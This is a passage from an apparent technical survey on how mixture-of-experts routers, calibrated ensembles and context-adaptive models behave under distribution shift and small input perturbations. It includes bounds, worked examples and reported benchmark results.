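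Honda and colleagues derive the pessimistic rule as the best protection against the worst possible weighting of the experts. With only two labels, it amounts to following the most confident expert. So the rule is less cautious than its name suggests, and it depends on confident experts being right.

The shifted test sets in the table contain examples chosen so that word overlap no longer indicates the right answer.

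| Model | Inference (MNLI): ordinary / shifted | Paraphrase (QQP): ordinary / shifted |
|---|---|---|
| BERT without experts | 84.4% / 55.2% | 91.5% / 36.7% |
| Experts with the learned router | 84.4% / 59.4% | 91.4% / 34.9% |
| Experts with equal weights | 83.0% / 63.6% | 89.1% / 47.0% |
| Experts with the pessimistic rule | 81.0% / 67.2% | 83.8% / 55.7% |

On the shifted paraphrase data, the learned router's accuracy was below chance, but the same experts did 12 points better with equal weights and 21 points better with the pessimistic rule. In a two-label task, the pessimistic rule is itself a way of routing, so the learned router fell at least 21 points short of the best possible routing among these experts. The standard deviations between runs were more than 8 points for the two fixed rules on this test, but the 21-point difference is larger.

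Coverage was better than the model's accuracy suggested, and selection was the weak point. Yet 55.7% is only a little better than guessing, and the pessimistic rule lowers the score on ordinary paraphrase data by almost 8 points. A developer who applied it to every input would lose those points even when nothing had shifted. Honda and colleagues suggest watching the router's weights for signs of a shift and switching to the pessimistic rule only when they appear. The network's weights would stay frozen, but the method would need a reliable signal that a shift had occurred.

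On a third task, which asks whether evidence supports a claim, equal weights raised accuracy on one shifted test set from 58.9% to 62.2%. They did not lower accuracy on ordinary data, and the pessimistic rule did no better on the shifted set.

### Combining an ordinary model with a robust one

Two experts may be enough if they have different weaknesses. *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (Kumar, Ma and colleagues, 2022) averages the predicted probabilities of an ordinary model and one trained to be more robust. The ensemble has no router, but the more confident model has more influence on each answer.

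Confidence is a useful guide only if both models express it on the same scale. The researchers therefore calibrated each model first, adjusting its probabilities until its average confidence matched its accuracy on ordinary validation data. Suppose the ordinary model gives a 99% probability that an animal is a cow and the robust model gives 10%, with "horse" as the only alternative. The average is 54.5%, so the pair answers "cow". If the ordinary model is overconfident and calibration changes the probabilities to 85% and 12%, the average drops to 48.5% and the answer becomes "horse".

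| Model | Ordinary data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 88.7% | 65.2% |
| Robust model | 86.8% | 72.3% |
| Calibrated pair | 90.3% | 74.5% |

These are averages over 11 natural shifts, such as satellite images from a new continent or drawings in place of photographs. The pair was more accurate than either model on both kinds of data. It needs twice the computation of a single model, but so do pairs of two ordinary or two robust models, which did worse. The gain therefore comes at least partly from combining models that rely on different features.

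Kumar and colleagues use a simplified model to explain when this works. It assumes that the two networks provide independent evidence about the label. In one of their datasets, the training photographs show sloth bears and black bears, while the test photographs show polar bears and brown bears. An ordinary model may rely on a sloth bear's shaggy mane. If the mane is missing, the model has little evidence for any label, so it assigns them nearly equal probabilities and the robust model determines the answer.

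The method works less well if the misleading feature is still present but now indicates the wrong label. The ordinary model then gives wrong answers with high confidence, and the pair's accuracy falls between those of its members. This happened on all three datasets where the researchers tested such a reversal. On one of them, Waterbirds, the ordinary models averaged 61% and the robust ones 83%, and the reported overall averages imply about 75% for the pairs. A developer who expected reversals would do better with the robust model alone.

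Tuning the weights for accuracy on ordinary validation data did not help. Over all 14 datasets, the tuned weights gave 72.1% accuracy on shifted data, compared with 74.7% for the equally weighted, calibrated pairs. Accuracy on ordinary data was about the same for both. As with Honda and colleagues' router, ordinary data contained too little information about which model to trust after a shift.

### Using more experts when the router is unsure

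A model can also vary how many experts it uses. One expert may be enough if the router gives it much more weight than the others, but a nearly even split suggests using several.

*Spend Experts Where You Are Unsure* (Saliencro, Desai and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models with small added experts. Its method, CARE, selects experts from the highest router weight down until their weights reach a chosen total. With a total of 0.8, a word whose top expert has a weight of 0.85 uses only that expert, while a word with weights of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10 uses four. If the selected experts disagree strongly, CARE adds up to two more. The developer sets the total so that the average number of experts matches a fixed budget, which allows a comparison with ordinary routing at equal computation.

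With an average of four experts per word, Saliencro and colleagues report 86.5% accuracy on eight reasoning tasks, compared with 86.0% for the best method that always uses four. They also report matching the accuracy of fixed routing with 12% fewer experts. These numbers deserve little weight because, in the table of results for one language model, two baselines differ by exactly 0.6 points on all eight tasks and two others by exactly 0.4, which would be extraordinary if the accuracies had been measured separately. The tasks are also standard benchmarks, so the gain is weak evidence of better accuracy in a new environment.

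The idea is reasonable when the router is uncertain, but it doesn't help when the router gives a high weight to the wrong expert. If one expert receives a weight of 0.85, the method selects only that expert. The check for disagreement then has no second output to compare, so it never adds another expert.

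## Where routing fails: drift, disagreement and miscalibration

A router can fail by picking the wrong expert in a new environment. It can also fail on familiar data, where a small disturbance can change an input's route and therefore its output. A static rule has no route to change, so adding a router to lower worst-environment risk may raise stability risk. After a shift, a mixture of reliable experts can also produce probabilities that no longer match the outcomes.

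### Two effects of one disturbance

Guo and colleagues separate what a disturbance does to the experts from what it does to the router. Suppose a disturbance changes the input from $x$ to $x'$ and the routing decision from $r$ to $r'$. The output then moves from $F(r,x)$ to $F(r',x')$. Between the two lies $F(r,x')$, the output that the disturbed input would have had on its original route. The total change can't exceed the sum of the two steps:

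$$d\big(F(r,x),F(r',x')\big) \;\le\; d\big(F(r,x),F(r,x')\big) + d\big(F(r,x'),F(r',x')\big)$$

Let $L_F$ be the largest ratio of output change to routing change for any disturbed input. Taking the worst allowed disturbance of each input and averaging over ordinary data gives

$$R_{\text{stab}} \;\le\; R_{\text{base}} + L_F\,R_{\text{route}}$$

Here $R_{\text{base}}$ is the stability risk with every route held fixed, and $R_{\text{route}}$ is the routing drift.

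For example, suppose the router splits an input 70/30 between two experts with outputs of 0.9 and 0.2, so the mixture's output is 0.69. A disturbance changes the experts' outputs to 0.85 and 0.25, and the split to 50/50. With the old split the output would be 0.67, but with the new one it is 0.55. The experts' sensitivity therefore accounts for 0.02 of the change. Routing drift accounts for the other 0.12, which is the weight that moved (0.2) times the gap between the experts' new outputs (0.6).

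The bound can be far too high because $L_F$ comes from the inputs on which the experts disagree most, and that disagreement does little harm if the router's choice is stable on those inputs. Suppose a hard router can switch experts on 10% of inputs. The experts differ by as much as 0.8 on some inputs, but by at most 0.05 on the ones where the router can switch. The bound then allows drift to add 0.08 to the stability risk, while the true addition is at most 0.005.

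### The slope near an even split

For soft routing, Puigcerver and colleagues calculate this effect at each input. Their router has a vector $s_i$ for each expert and gives that expert the score $s_i \cdot x$. It then makes the weights $p_i$ proportional to the exponentials of the scores. By the product rule, the slope of the mixture has one part from the experts' own slopes and another from the changing weights:

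$$\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert \;\le\; \sum_i p_i(x)\,L_i \;+\; \Big\lVert \sum_i p_i(x)\,f_i(x)\,\big(s_i-\bar s(x)\big)\Big\rVert$$

$L_i$ is the Lipschitz constant of expert $i$, and $\bar s(x)$ is the average of the router's vectors, weighted by $p_i(x)$. With two experts, the router's part simplifies to

$$p_1\,p_2\,|f_1-f_2|\,\lVert s_1-s_2\rVert$$

When the router splits evenly between the two experts, $p_1p_2 = 0.25$. If the experts' outputs are 0.9 and 0.1 and the router's vectors are 8 apart, the router adds $0.25 \times 0.8 \times 8 = 1.6$ to the upper bound on the local slope. It adds much less if the experts nearly agree or the router strongly prefers one of them.

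| Router's split | Added slope, outputs 0.9 and 0.1 | Added slope, outputs 0.55 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 90/10 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| 99/1 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

At the even split, a disturbance of length 0.1 in the most harmful direction changes the weights to about 69/31. Even if neither expert's output changes, the mixture's output rises from 0.50 to 0.65.

### Why hard routing can jump

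Multiplying the router's vectors by ten raises the added slope at an even split from 1.6 to 16, but it also makes the undecided region ten times narrower. As the scale increases further, the router approaches hard routing. In that limit, the router doesn't affect the slope away from the border between two experts, but the output jumps by the full difference of 0.8 at the border.

A function with a jump has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the guarantee based on that constant gives no useful bound for a hard-routed model. The model's stability risk can still be low if few inputs lie near a border between experts. With two experts, an input's distance from the border is the difference between its two scores divided by $\lVert s_1-s_2\rVert$. If the scores differ by 2 and $\lVert s_1-s_2\rVert$ is 8, a disturbance shorter than 0.25 can't switch the expert. If 5% of inputs lie close enough to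 switch, and the two experts' outputs differ by 0.8 there, the jumps add at most 0.04 to the stability risk.

### When experts are smoother than one dense model

Routing can also lower the other part of the bound, because each expert has a simpler task than a dense model, which handles every input with the same weights. Puigcerver and colleagues prove this for linear models with a fixed assignment of examples to experts.

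Suppose one group of inputs varies only in its first coordinate, with target $3x_1$, and another varies only in its second, with target $3x_2$. The two experts need weight vectors (3, 0) and (0, 3), each of length 3, while a dense model that fits both groups needs (3, 3), which has length 4.24. When the groups lie in perpendicular directions like this, the squared length of the dense model's weight vector is the sum of the experts' squared lengths. If $E$ experts have weight vectors of equal length, each expert's Lipschitz constant is therefore $1/\sqrt{E}$ times the dense model's, or a quarter of it with 16 experts.

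This matches the best improvement possible under Bubeck and Sellke's size bound, since $E$ experts have $E$ times as many parameters. The advantage shrinks as the groups' directions overlap, and it can reverse. For example, suppose one group has inputs near 1, the other has inputs near −1, and every target is 1. The experts then need weights of 1 and −1, while the best dense model has a weight of 0. The dense model is smoother, but it outputs 0 for every input and fits neither group.

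The theorem fixes the assignments in advance, so it does not account for the router. In a complete mixture, the gain from smoother experts has to outweigh the slope or jumps that the router adds.

### Attacks on a routed image classifier

Puigcerver and colleagues tested the balance between these effects on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. In the routed version, every second feed-forward layer is a mixture of 32 experts, and the router sends each patch to two of them. They pretrained the networks on a private collection of about 300 million images and fine-tuned them on ImageNet.

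| Network | Operations per image | Parameters | Clean ImageNet error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 8.9 billion | 102 million | 19.3% |
| 32 experts | 12.4 billion | 981 million | 17.8% |
| Larger dense | 17.9 billion | 194 million | 17.2% |

They then attacked each network with a 40-step search for harmful pixel changes. Over a wide range of attack sizes, the routed network made fewer errors than the smaller dense one and about as many errors as the larger dense one. The routed network used 39% more operations than the smaller dense one, although the researchers describe the two as needing the same amount of computation.

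A fairer test varied the number of experts from 2 to 32 but ran only two per patch, which kept computation between 12.1 and 12.4 billion operations. On the pretraining task, accuracy under attack improved with the number of experts up to 16. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, all the networks with more than two experts did about equally well. Extra experts can therefore improve robustness with almost no extra computation, but the benefit depends on the task.

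The attacks changed many of the routes. For each patch, the researchers counted all the experts it used before or after the attack and measured the fraction it used at only one of those times. A patch that swaps one of its two experts scores two thirds. In one early layer, the average reached about 0.2 under the standard attack and about 0.5 under a stronger one, AutoPGD. An average of 0.5 would result if three quarters of the patches swapped one expert and the rest swapped none. The routed network still kept its lead over the smaller dense network under AutoPGD.

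Puigcerver and colleagues suggest that neighbouring experts give similar outputs near the border between them, so a switch does little harm. This explanation fits the formula for the slope, but they inferred it from the network's accuracy and did not compare the experts' outputs directly. Their measure also ignores how much weight the router gives each expert. Replacing an expert with 5% of the weight counts as much as replacing one with 50%, so some of the switches may have been unimportant.

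An attacker could also try to overload a few experts, because in this design an expert that receives too many patches may skip some of them. Adding this aim to the attack gave no significant advantage.

They also fine-tuned the dense and routed networks with adversarial training, using perturbations of up to 8/255. The routed network again made fewer errors over a wide range of attack sizes, and its routes generally changed less than they had after ordinary fine-tuning. Clean error rose by about 32 points for both, to 51.7% for the dense network and 49.8% for the routed one. Because the procedure trained the router and the experts together, the result doesn't show how much a steadier router contributed.

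### Equal shares can hide changed routes

A simpler way to monitor a router is to track the share of inputs that each expert receives, but this can miss a complete change of routes. Suppose experts A and B each receive half of the patches. If an attack sends all of A's patches to B and all of B's to A, the shares stay at 50% even though every patch has changed expert.

*FaceMoE* (Narayan and Patel, 2026) proposes a system for recognising faces in blurred or low-resolution pictures. Its router sends each patch of the picture to two of three experts. One expert mainly receives edges, hair and background, another receives smooth areas such as cheeks, and the third receives landmarks such as eyes. Because training includes the usual loss term that balances the experts' shares of patches, nearly equal shares under attack would be weak evidence that the patches around the eyes still reach the expert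 for landmarks.

FaceMoE's training also penalises large router scores, which Narayan and Patel say makes routing more stable. With soft routing, smaller scores make the weights change more gradually. But halving every score doesn't change how the experts rank, so by itself it would not stop a disturbance from changing which two experts a patch uses.

### When calibrated experts form an uncalibrated mixture

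When a calibrated model gives events a 70% chance, 70% of them happen. *Toward Calibrated Mixture-of-Experts Under Distribution Shift* (Wong, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a mixture of calibrated experts is itself calibrated.

Under hard routing, a mixture of calibrated experts stays calibrated for a broad class of shifts. Suppose expert A handles daytime photographs and expert B handles night ones, and both are calibrated on the photographs they receive. If the share of night photographs rises from 10% to 90%, labels given a 70% probability are still correct 70% of the time, whichever expert assigns them. In general, the mixture stays calibrated as long as the outcome frequency stays the same for each combination of expert and reported probability.

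A shift can break calibration within a single expert. If expert A reports 0.7 for both foggy and rainy scenes, and the true frequencies are 0.8 and 0.6, then it is calibrated when the two are equally common but becomes miscalibrated when fog is more common. A dense classifier has the same weakness. Hard routing protects only against changes in how often the model uses each expert.

Under soft routing, a change in how often different mixtures of experts occur can be enough to harm calibration. The reported probability is a weighted average of the experts' outputs, and many combinations of weights and outputs produce the same number. Suppose two routing patterns both lead the model to report 0.7, but the event occurs in 80% of cases with the first pattern and 60% with the second. If the patterns are equally common, the event occurs in 70% of cases overall and the model looks calibrated. If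 90% of cases in a new environment follow the first pattern and 10% follow the second, the event's frequency is $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.78$, although the model still reports 0.7. With the proportions reversed, the frequency is 0.62 and the model is overconfident.

Wong and colleagues turn this into a general formula. Let $S$ be the routing pattern, meaning all the weights and expert outputs together, and let $m(S)$ be the frequency of the event for that pattern. Let $a(S)$ be the factor by which the pattern becomes more or less common in the new environment. Among inputs for which the model reports $p$, the gap between the true frequency and the reported one is

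$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[a(S)\,(m(S)-p)\,\big|\,f(x)=p\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[a(S)\,\big|\,f(x)=p\big]}$$

where the averages are over the training distribution. In the example, the factors are 1.8 and 0.2, which gives a gap of 0.08. The model stays calibrated under every such change only if $m(S) = p$ for practically every pattern, so that no errors have to cancel.

Calibrating the experts doesn't ensure this. Under soft routing, an expert is calibrated if its errors, weighted by the router's weight for that expert on each input, average to zero. Adding these conditions across experts proves only that the mixture's average prediction equals the average outcome. The experts may also lose their calibration under the shift. If the inputs in the example were the only ones, the average prediction would be 0.7 and the average outcome 0.78, so at least one expert would no longer be calibrated.

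Hard routing makes calibration easier to preserve than soft routing does when the environment changes, but its output can jump when a disturbance moves an input across a routing boundary.

### Training the mixture on its worst examples

A developer can't know in advance which routing patterns will become more common. Wong and colleagues therefore use a high training loss as a sign that the mixture's prediction is wrong for a pattern, and give such examples more weight. In a batch with losses $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n$, example $i$ receives the weight

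$$q_i = \frac{e^{\kappa\,\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\kappa\,\ell_j}}$$

where $\kappa$ sets the strength of the effect. With $\kappa = 1$, two examples with losses of 0.2 and 1.2 receive weights of 27% and 73%.

Some examples have a high loss simply because they are ambiguous or mislabeled. A second version of the method, Robust Filtered, keeps the ordinary loss on all examples and adds the reweighted loss only for those where the mixture does worse than its best expert or the experts disagree substantially.

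The table shows how networks with four experts and soft routing performed on images that people found hard to label, on online comments that mention a demographic group, and on sketches after training on photographs, paintings and cartoons. Each entry gives accuracy and then calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting the predictions into groups by confidence.

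| Method | Ambiguous images | Comments | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single classifier | 64.8% / 0.276 | 86.7% / 0.105 | 63.7% / 0.217 |
| Ordinary mixture | 63.7% / 0.281 | 86.6% / 0.108 | 66.7% / 0.183 |
| Mixture with calibrated experts | 63.7% / 0.262 | 86.6% / 0.101 | 66.7% / 0.190 |
| Robust mixture, all examples reweighted | 61.2% / 0.074 | 86.8% / 0.037 | 66.6% / 0.033 |
| Robust Filtered | 62.4% / 0.122 | 86.9% / 0.040 | 67.0% / 0.065 |

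Calibrating each expert separately made little difference, while both new methods greatly reduced the calibration error. On the images people agreed about least, the ordinary mixture was correct about 60% of the time but had an average confidence of nearly 90%. The new methods became less confident as human agreement fell.

Improving calibration sometimes lowered accuracy. On paintings, reweighting all examples reduced the calibration error from 0.141 to 0.088 but lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 69.2%. It also raised the calibration error from 0.055 to 0.090 on the full set of images that the ambiguous ones came from. Robust Filtered reduced that error to 0.013 and lowered accuracy by one point.

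These experiments show that the training method works, but they are weak evidence that routing caused the original problem. On the ambiguous images, the single classifier was about as badly calibrated as the ordinary mixture. The main comparison includes neither a hard-routed model nor a single classifier trained with the reweighted loss, so the method might help a network without experts just as much.

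### Absorbing small changes with a codebook

STEM-GNN's codebook, a form of vector quantisation, can absorb small disturbances. The final layer receives only the codebook entry nearest to a node's vector, so its input stays the same unless a different entry becomes the nearest.

The margin determines how much change this can absorb. It is the distance from the vector to the second-nearest entry minus the distance to the nearest. If the vector moves by an amount $\delta$, the distance to the nearest entry grows by at most $\delta$, and the distance to any other entry shrinks by at most $\delta$. The choice therefore stays the same if

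$$\delta < \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{margin}$$

With distances of 0.3 and 0.9, the margin is 0.6, so any movement shorter than 0.3 does not change the codebook's output. This holds whether the experts or the router caused the movement, because the codebook comes after both.

A larger movement can switch the entry, and the vector then jumps, much as the output does under hard routing. The jump is at most the greatest distance between two entries, and Guo and colleagues limit its effect on the output by penalizing the final layer's weights. If the entries are at most 2 apart and the final layer has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5, a switch can change the output by at most 1.

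At a perturbation rate of 10%, 6.2% of the codebook choices switched on WikiCS, where the average margin was 0.62, and 15.4% switched on PubMed, where the average margin was 0.29. Fewer choices are expected to switch when margins are larger, but the guarantee depends on the smallest margin rather than the average. The network splits each vector into four parts and quantises them separately, so one part near a border is enough to change the result.

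The codebook and the penalty reduce the effect of routing drift on the output, but they do not make the router itself steadier. In the bound, this corresponds to lowering $L_F$ while $R_{\text{route}}$ stays the same.

### What the codebook and the penalty are worth

Guo and colleagues removed both components together and tested the remaining mixture after randomly setting half or more of the node features to zero.

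| Dataset and share of features masked | Full model | Without codebook and penalty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, 50% | 75.98% | 75.41% | 0.57 |
| Cora, 60% | 73.77% | 71.48% | 2.29 |
| PubMed, 50% | 74.50% | 74.31% | 0.19 |
| PubMed, 60% | 74.32% | 71.65% | 2.67 |

The two components made little difference at 50% masking but helped noticeably at 60%. The guarantee for the codebook covers only small movements, so it doesn't readily explain why the benefit appeared under heavy masking. Guo and colleagues credit the two components together with limiting the damage after a codebook entry switches. They don't report how much results varied between runs for this test, so it's hard to know how reliable the sudden increase in benefit is.

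Another test removed one component at a time and averaged accuracy over masking rates from 20% to 80%. Across Cora, PubMed and WikiCS, accuracy fell by an average of 0.8 points without the codebook, 0.9 without the penalty and 1.1 without the experts. The experts therefore seem to have improved stability in this model, even though routing gives disturbances another way to affect the output.

Quantisation also discards information, which can reduce clean accuracy. On FB15K-237, where the model must choose among 237 types of relation between two items, the full model scored 90.26%, compared with 92.39% without the codebook. Guo and colleagues suspect that the codebook blurs distinctions between the many relation types. Across all eight clean benchmarks, though, the codebook improved accuracy on average.

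### Preparing experts for misrouted inputs

In *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, Teng, Li and Wen (2026) try to reduce how much the router's mistakes hurt a language model's performance, as MEDRO does for classifiers. Ordinary training exposes an expert to few of the words that the router usually sends elsewhere, so the expert may perform badly when it receives them.

The method assigns part of each word's loss to the experts that processed it, in proportion to each expert's routing weight and the size of its output. It keeps a running average of the loss assigned to each expert and gives experts with higher averages more weight in the training objective. It doesn't change the router or the computation per word.

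To test the method, the researchers forced words to go to experts that the router had ranked in the middle. The extra loss from this misrouting was 4.3% smaller than with standard training, so most of the damage remained. In a model with 10.3 billion parameters, average accuracy on seven ordinary benchmarks rose from 66.3% to 67.7%.

The method may not work quite as its name suggests. The larger model used a step size of 0.01, so an expert whose assigned loss is higher by 1 receives only about 1% more weight. Unless the assigned losses differ greatly, the method weights the experts almost equally. An expert's assigned loss also depends on how many words it receives, so a poor expert that receives few words can get less weight than a good one that receives many. Teng and colleagues report less variation in loss between experts, but the formula leaves some doubt about how much of the gain comes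 from focusing on the weakest ones.

### Stable routes and suitable experts

The most stable way of combining experts can give the worst results. In *Expert-Data Alignment Governs Generation Quality in Decentralized Diffusion Models*, Villagra, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Its eight experts are complete networks, each trained separately on a different cluster of images. At every step, a router sets each expert's weight.

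Using all eight experts at every step made the process least sensitive to small disturbances, but the images were much worse than with only the router's two highest-ranked experts. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures image quality by comparing the statistics of generated and real images, was 47.9 with all eight experts and 22.6 with two (lower is better).

Villagra and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the experts' training data matched the image in progress. They ranked the eight training clusters by distance from that image, with 1 as the closest. The two selected experts had an average rank of 1.96, whereas the average over all eight is always 4.5. Most experts in the full average were therefore making predictions for an image unlike their training data, and averaging their conflicting predictions gave a smooth result that matched none of the clusters.

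Some of their other evidence is weaker. They report that the selected experts' predictions deviated from the combined prediction by 3.6 degrees on average, compared with 5.1 degrees for the others. But the combined prediction blends the selected experts' predictions, so those experts would tend to be closer to it even if they were no more accurate.

The result seems to contradict Honda and colleagues' language experiments, in which weighting all experts equally worked better than the learned router after a shift. The language experts shared most of their parameters and were trained on the same dataset, so each could give a reasonable answer to most inputs. The image experts shared no parameters, and each was trained on only one cluster. Averaging more experts makes the output more stable in both cases, but it improves the answer only if the added experts perform well on the input.

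## What context or updating adds to frozen weights

A router often can't tell which hospital a scan came from using that scan alone. Other scans from the same hospital may make this clear, so a frozen model that also receives them can adjust its prediction. The alternative is to keep updating the weights after release.

| Available when the model predicts | What it can reveal | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
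| One input | The environment, if the input carries a sign of it | The prediction for that input |
| A batch of unlabelled inputs from the same environment | How inputs are distributed there | Predictions made with that batch |
| Labelled examples from the environment | How inputs relate to labels there | Predictions made with those examples |
| Weight updates | Nothing beyond the data behind the update | All later predictions |

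Updating the weights on unlabelled inputs adds no information beyond what those inputs contain. However, the update persists, and it can work on a network that did not learn to use context during training.

### How a batch identifies a hospital

In the earlier example of the conflict floor, the same scan had label 1 with probability 0.9 in environment A and 0.2 in environment B, and no function of the scan alone could have a worst-case error below 0.5. Now suppose that A and B are hospitals, and that 60% of the other scans are bright at A and 40% at B. Before release, the developer fixes a rule that answers 1 if most scans in the batch are bright and 0 otherwise.

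| Extra information | Chance of applying the wrong hospital's rule | Worst-case error on the disputed scan |
|---|---|---|
| None (answer at random) | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 unlabelled scan | 40% | 0.44 |
| 5 unlabelled scans | 32% | 0.39 |
| 25 unlabelled scans | 15% | 0.29 |
| 101 unlabelled scans | 2% | 0.21 |
| The hospital's name | 0% | 0.20 |

The earlier limit still holds for every function of a single scan. But this model takes both the scan and the batch as input, and most large batches are more likely at one hospital than at the other. The conflict floor is therefore lower for this larger input.

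If half the scans were bright at both hospitals, an unlabelled batch of any size would be useless, but labelled examples would still help. Taking the correct label of one earlier copy of the disputed scan as the answer for the next copy reduces the worst-case error to 0.32. Taking the majority label of three earlier copies reduces it to 0.26.

### Predictors that take the input distribution as an argument

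*Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2017) studies predictors of the form $f(P_X, x)$, where $P_X$ is the distribution of inputs in the environment. Its main example is flow cytometry, which measures several properties of each cell in a blood sample. A pathologist must separate one type of cell from the rest, and the boundary differs between patients. The pathologist finds the boundary from the distribution of all the patient's cells, without any labels for that patient.

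The method learns from past patients whose cells an expert has already sorted. It measures the similarity of two cells from different patients as

$$k\big((P_1,x_1),(P_2,x_2)\big) = k_P(P_1,P_2)\,k_X(x_1,x_2)$$

where $k_P$ compares the patients' cell distributions and $k_X$ compares the cells. If two cells have a similarity of 0.8, the product is 0.72 when the patients' similarity is 0.9, but only 0.08 when it is 0.1. A past patient with a similar blood sample therefore has more influence on the result.

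Blanchard and colleagues prove that if the input distribution fully determines the labeling rule, the best predictor of this form reaches the lowest possible risk in almost every environment. The predictor needs no labels from the new environment. However, the result assumes that the predictor receives the exact input distribution, and in practice it receives a finite sample.

Zhang, Marklund and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Risk Minimization*, apply the idea to neural networks. A second network $h$, with its own weights $\phi$, turns the prediction network's weights $\theta$ and a batch of $K$ inputs into temporary weights:

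$$\theta' = h(\theta, x_1,\dots,x_K;\phi)$$

During training, the program repeatedly picks one environment, computes $\theta'$ from a batch of that environment's inputs, and measures the adapted network's loss on the batch's labels. It then changes $\theta$ and $\phi$ to reduce this loss. After release, $\theta$ and $\phi$ can stay frozen, since $\theta'$ is an intermediate result that the program can discard after each batch.

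One of their examples is a handwritten character that could be a "2" or an "a", depending on the writer. The adaptive model classified it as a "2" with two unlabelled characters for context, but correctly classified it as an "a" with a batch of 50. They report accuracy gains of 1% to 4% over earlier methods on several image classification problems.

*Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes statistical models, prompted language models and mixtures of experts in the same way: context $c$ determines parameters $\theta(c)$, and the model predicts with $f(x;\theta(c))$. For squared loss, fixed features and a linear final layer, the paper proves that adapting parameters explicitly and routing implicitly are both equivalent to one regression on joint features of the input and the context. The proof doesn't cover deep networks that learn their features, but it shows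 that the distinction between using context and changing parameters depends partly on how the model is described.

### Reading earlier inputs one by one

A summary of a batch can lose details of individual inputs. In *Context is Environment*, Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023) therefore let a transformer read all the earlier unlabelled inputs from an environment when predicting each label. In training, each sequence comes from a single environment. They prove that, with enough context from a training environment, the ideal version of this predictor does as well as one given the environment's identity. The proof assumes that the context eventually reveals everything relevant about the environment.

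The guarantee for new environments is narrower. Unlabelled inputs may form two clear clusters, such as healthy and sick patients, without showing which cluster is which. The theorem therefore requires the new environment to be closer to some training environment than to any training environment with its two labels swapped.

The table shows accuracy in the worst test environment. Camelyon17 has only one test hospital.

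| Test data | Ordinary training | Context method, no context | With 25 inputs | With 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting from new writers (FEMNIST) | 59.0% | 59.8% | 69.3% | 70.6% |
| Rotated digits | 80.8% | 82.5% | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Tissue images (Camelyon17) | 68.6% | 92.0% | 90.7% | 90.8% |
| Corrupted photographs (Tiny ImageNet-C) | 9.5% | 18.8% | 19.2% | 19.4% |

On handwriting, nearly all the gain comes from the context, as the theory predicts. On tissue images, the method reaches its best accuracy without any context from the new hospital, so the gain must come from the training procedure. The architecture can't explain it, because the same transformer trained without context scored only 50.1% on these images. The 68.6% baseline is also weak, since Jeong and colleagues reported 84.2% for ordinary training with pretrained weights.

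Gupta and colleagues also trained a version on sequences that mixed inputs from different environments. With 100 context inputs, its accuracy for the worst writer was 62.9%, almost 8 points below the original's, while its accuracy on tissue images was practically the same. Information about the environment therefore mattered for handwriting but apparently not for the tissue images.

### When context adds nothing

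Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, prove that a batch $S$ can improve the best possible prediction of $Y$ from $X$ only if two conditions hold. With $E$ for the environment and $I$ for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, they are

$$I(E;S \mid X) > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad I(Y;E \mid X) > 0$$

The batch helps only if it reveals something about the environment that the input does not, and if the environment affects the label even when the input is known. The two hospitals above meet both conditions. Pure covariate shift fails the second, because the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same across environments.

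Meeting both conditions is not always enough. Suppose a batch distinguishes hospital A from B and C but can't separate B from C, and B and C are equally common. If the disputed scan has label 1 with probability 0.5 at A, 0.9 at B and 0.1 at C, the average over B and C is also 0.5, so the batch does not help with that scan.

By training models with and without the batch, and with and without the environment's name, a developer can estimate before release whether a batch identifies the environment better than a single input does, and whether knowing the environment improves predictions. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, one picture was enough to identify the style, and context did not help. On OfficeHome, another collection of pictures in several styles, a batch helped identify the style, but even giving the model the style's name did not improve its predictions.

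Context can also reduce accuracy if it predicts the rule only in the training environments, which Yao and colleagues call spurious adaptation. Suppose a third hospital has mostly bright scans, like A, but labels the disputed scan as B does. With a batch of 101 scans, the model almost always applies A's rule, and its error is 0.79, worse than the 0.50 from random guessing. A larger batch makes the model apply the wrong rule more consistently.

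### Using a batch to choose between models

A batch can also show that the environment is unfamiliar. Müller and colleagues tested this on coloured digits. In training, the background colour matched the label 80% or 90% of the time, while the digit's shape matched it only 75%. In the new environment, the colour matched 10% of the time. When the batch resembled the training data, their program used a model that relied on colour; otherwise, it used one that relied only on shape.

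| Method | Familiar environments | New environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 84.6% | 10.2% |
| Shape-only model | 72.8% | 73.1% |
| Choice based on a batch | 84.1% | 73.1% |
| Choice based on one picture | 84.0% | 14.0% |

A whole batch of digits in unusual colours is strong evidence of a shift, but a single one is not, because the training data contain some too. The method avoids most of the usual loss of accuracy, but it needs a reliable model that uses only shape, which the researchers assumed they already had.

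A system can also refuse to predict. Stavropoulos studies learners that may reject the test data when they can't certify a good result, but must accept if training and test inputs have the same distribution. Even when a learner accepts, the error guarantee includes the joint error $\lambda$, because the labels may follow a new rule on inputs that look familiar.

### Labelled examples in the context

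Language models can often perform a new task from a few solved examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. This is called in-context learning. The solved examples can reveal a new rule for assigning labels, which unlabelled inputs would not show.

More examples make the model less dependent on its training, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the tasks in training are straight lines through zero, with slopes that average 0 and have a variance of 1. The new task has a slope of 3, and each example gives one measurement of that slope with a noise variance of 1. The best estimate under the training assumptions combines the measurements with the expected slope of 0. After $n$ examples, it is too low by 3/($n$ + 1) on average, which is 1 for two examples and 0.1 for 29.

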